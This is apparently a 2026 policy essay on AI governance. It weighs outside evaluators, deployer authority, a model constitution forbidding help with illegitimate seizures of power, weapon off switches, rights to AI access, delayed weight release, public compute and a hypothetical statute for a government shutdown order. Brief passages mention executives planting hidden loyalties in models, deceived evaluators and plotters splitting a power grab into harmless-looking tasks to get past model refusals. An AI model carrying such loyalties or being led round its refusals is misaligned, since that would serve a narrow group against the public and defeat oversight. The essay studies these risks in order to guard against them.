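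Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. These evaluators can investigate and raise warnings, which helps with expert scrutiny. A chief executive who wanted to build a hidden loyalty into a model would have to deceive more people, but the evaluators could not block the model's release if they discovered the loyalty.

### Leaving decisions with the organisation that uses the model

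A company that makes AI for a hospital cannot know whether a patient's file should go to an insurer. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the hospital should decide, because it knows the facts and will answer for a mistake. The developer or another upstream authority would still decide whether a dangerous capability should be available at all. If a decision involved both a danger to the patient and a dangerous capability, the hospital and the upstream authority would both have to agree.

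Companies already approve some AI agents' actions this way. Wang finds that official guidance in the US, Singapore and Japan puts much of the responsibility on organisations that use AI. The proposal would reduce developers' power over their customers. Wang admits that his closeness to a system for recording such approvals may bias him in its favour.

The principle is less convincing when the user is a government. In the Pentagon dispute, it seems to favour the Pentagon, which gives the orders and knows the military situation. But if an agency uses Claude for mass surveillance, most of the consequences fall on the people it watches, who had no part in the decision and may never learn of it. Authority should therefore move to the user only where the people affected can hold the user to account.

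### Models that refuse to help with a coup

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models that is meant to preserve something like soldiers' power to refuse orders. Under the constitution, Claude should never help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to courts and elections, and whether the action is open or depends on secrecy.

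Anthropic already trains models on its constitution, which makes this one of the few proposals in use. If it worked, every copy of Claude would refuse to help a would-be autocrat. But nobody has tested it in a real attempt to seize power, and a skilled plotter could divide the work into tasks that each look harmless. The constitution also doesn't cover every specialised model, and the protection might matter most in military ones.

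A safety rule in the constitution also limits what refusals can achieve. Claude may refuse to take part in something wrong but should not resist legitimate efforts to correct or shut it down. This is sensible while nobody can be sure that an AI system has good values. But it means refusals can't replace checks on the people who control training, since they could train a more obedient model. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can do the same.

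For fully autonomous weapons, Amodei would give a court or legal review panel an off switch, train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or do both. He would also ban their use inside the country. These rules would limit the government directly and restore some of the check lost when weapons replace soldiers who could refuse orders. The armed forces could resist the off switch because an enemy could attack it, so it would need very good security.

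### Guaranteed access for people who check power

Amodei proposes a right to AI for people facing government action. This right could extend the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, or the constitutional right to a lawyer. If a tax office used AI to find errors in a bakery's accounts, the baker could use an equally capable model to find errors in the tax office's case.

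Equal capability would not be enough, because the tax office might spend $50,000 running its model while the baker could afford only $50. A fair rule would give both sides a similar computing budget for the case and give the baker the records the office's model had used. The right to a lawyer shows why funding matters. American states have had to provide lawyers for poor defendants in serious criminal cases since 1963, but many public defenders have far too many clients.

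Equal access could also give a powerful hacking tool to a defendant in a hacking case, if prosecutors had used a model like Mythos 5. Courts already handle a similar problem in trials that involve secrets by showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. They could give the model to a vetted defence expert, who would share only the results with the defendant. Agencies would probably still oppose the rule, because it would make some of their cases harder to win.

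The right applies only once the government acts against someone. It doesn't help a legislator who is deciding whether to open an inquiry, a reporter who is looking for a scandal, or a person who doesn't know that the police are watching them. Legislatures would need their own evaluators and computing budget, along with the power to demand the records of an agency's AI system. Courts would need technical staff who don't work for either side.

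Journalists are harder to provide for, because a government that decides who counts as a journalist can exclude its critics. A computing grant open to any non-profit newsroom, with an independent body to hear appeals, would be safer than a list of approved reporters. Newsrooms with sources to protect should run the model on their own machines. No country has tried all of these proposals together. They would do more for courts, legislatures and the press than publishing a model's weights would, while giving fewer criminals access to a stronger model.

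### Delayed weights, public computers and shares

A delayed release would give defenders time for repairs before the model's weights became public. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the largest version nine months after announcing it. A law could require publication after, say, 18 months, unless a court agreed that a specific danger remained. That delay would be long enough for the hypothetical hospital network that needs 18 months for repairs, but not for a five-year effort to prepare for a new pathogen.

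Releasing 18-month-old weights would add little today, because open models are only about three months behind closed ones. The rule would matter mainly if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. Developers would oppose losing control of their property, and export officials might object to any release that helped a rival state.

Public computers would help people run the models. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, mentions two existing efforts, the EU's AI Factories and the US National AI Research Resource. But whoever allocates time on a public computer also becomes a gatekeeper. Lovén argues that adopting only one of these policies can backfire, because open weights alone leave power with the owners of the chips, and public compute alone leaves users dependent on the developers and the allocation committee. This argument is about incentives and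 has no measurements behind it, and either policy alone could still help some people. Still, it is a good reason to attach open-weight requirements and published allocation rules to public money from the beginning.

Switzerland has gone further with its public national model, Apertus. But its largest version has 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3, so it is more useful for inspection and national independence than for matching a government that uses a frontier model.

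Konwinski's research commons would be bigger, funded by public and philanthropic money, with help from companies. His precedent is the internet, which stayed open because researchers created shared protocols that anyone could use without permission. Unlike a protocol, which costs little to copy, each generation of frontier models needs another expensive training run. Someone would have to keep paying, and the funders could use their money to influence the research. Having several funders and a board elected by researchers would reduce that danger.

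Direct public control over training faces the same problem of scale. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, conclude that no community-based process can realistically overcome the cost of training a foundation model, the large general model that others adapt. They see more room for communities to participate in adapting one. In an earlier project they cite, contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. People who adapt a model can change what it does for their community, but they have no vote on what the original developer builds.

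Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in 2025. It requires the state to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule before it restricts people's lawful use of their own computing resources. This could protect a newsroom's server from a hostile state government. The law does not provide hardware to people who lack it, and a state law could not have blocked the June order, which rested on federal law.

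Public shareholding would spread profits more than access. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own. A 5% stake in a company valued at $2 trillion, roughly what Anthropic was seeking, would be worth $100 billion, or about $290 for each of 340 million Americans. Dividends on that would not replace a salary, though the amount could grow. Shares in a person's own name would be harder for a government to take away than a monthly payment.

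Voting rights are harder to handle, because a government that held and voted the shares would gain influence over a company it might want to use against its citizens. In 2025 the US took roughly a tenth of the chip maker Intel but agreed to vote with the board on most matters, which limited both government interference and public control. Independent trustees or elected representatives could vote the public's shares instead, although existing shareholders would resist losing influence.

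### The June order under a statute

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Politico report that, by late June, AI executives who had supported deregulation were calling the administration's improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. The example below supposes that Congress had already passed Anthropic's framework with all its protections against overreach, and its deadlines are invented.

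| Stage | What happened in June | What the statute would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Anthropic says it received only a verbal account of the bypass | The agency sends the evidence to Anthropic on day 1 |
| Testing | Anthropic tested rival models itself during the shutdown | An evaluator picked at random tests Fable 5 and its rivals by day 3 |
| Decision | Commerce decided alone | The agency asks a court to act if the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe |
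| Emergency | The order took effect at once, with no published end date | The agency may act at once against an imminent catastrophe, but its order lapses on day 7 unless a court upholds it |
| Scope | Foreigners in law, everyone in practice | Measures that reduce the danger, applied to every equally capable model |

The evaluator would probably have confirmed Anthropic's report that even small, cheap models could write the same demonstration attack. If so, the agency would have had no violation to take to court, and Fable 5 would have stayed available. If the agency had ordered an emergency shutdown first, customers would have lost the model for at most a week instead of 19 days. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks said, the agency could have shut the model down the same evening and kept it off with a judge's approval. The statute would therefore have weakened security only slightly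 in the case the government feared.

Anthropic's framework would still need several additions. It relies on risk reports every six months, so Congress would have to let new evidence trigger a quick evaluation. Congress would also have to forbid the agency to renew an emergency order on the same evidence, since repeated renewals could extend a one-week order to a year. Customers such as Legion LegalTech would need a right to be heard.

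Congress would also have to make the statute the only legal way to order this kind of shutdown. Otherwise Commerce could avoid the evaluator and the court by sending another letter under export law. Even with that change, the appeal would depend on judges being willing to question a national security claim, and in the Pentagon case two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel deferred to the government.

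### Which checks the designs restore

| Design | Check it would restore | Misuse risk it would leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing with court approval for blocks | Expert scrutiny of developers, judicial scrutiny of officials | Foreign models, stolen weights and dangers the tests miss |
| Waiting periods and embedded evaluators | Early warning about a company's internal models | Developers outside the law, or a deceived evaluator |
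| Published access criteria with outside appeal | Users' ability to contest an exclusion | Dangerous applicants who meet the criteria |
| A trust or supervisor with power to stop a system | Refusal inside the company | Harm that looks acceptable when the company decides |
| Final decisions with the organisation using the model | Customers' independence from developers | Users who harm people to whom they don't answer |
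| Models trained to refuse illegitimate seizures of power | Part of soldiers' and officials' power to refuse | Retrained models and plots split into harmless-looking tasks |
| Equal AI for people facing government action | Courts and fair hearings | Leaks through defendants or their experts |
| Models and compute for legislatures and newsrooms | Legislative inquiry and a free press | Theft, or misuse by an approved organisation |
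| Delayed release of weights | Ability to leave a supplier | Any weakness still unrepaired at release, with no recall |
| Public compute, public models and a research commons | Competition and independent research | Misuse of public machines and of any published weights |
| Right-to-compute laws | Owners' protection from their state government | Harmful use that the state discovers too late |
| Public shares with independent votes | Some public influence over company leaders | Nearly all existing misuse risk, since access stays the same |
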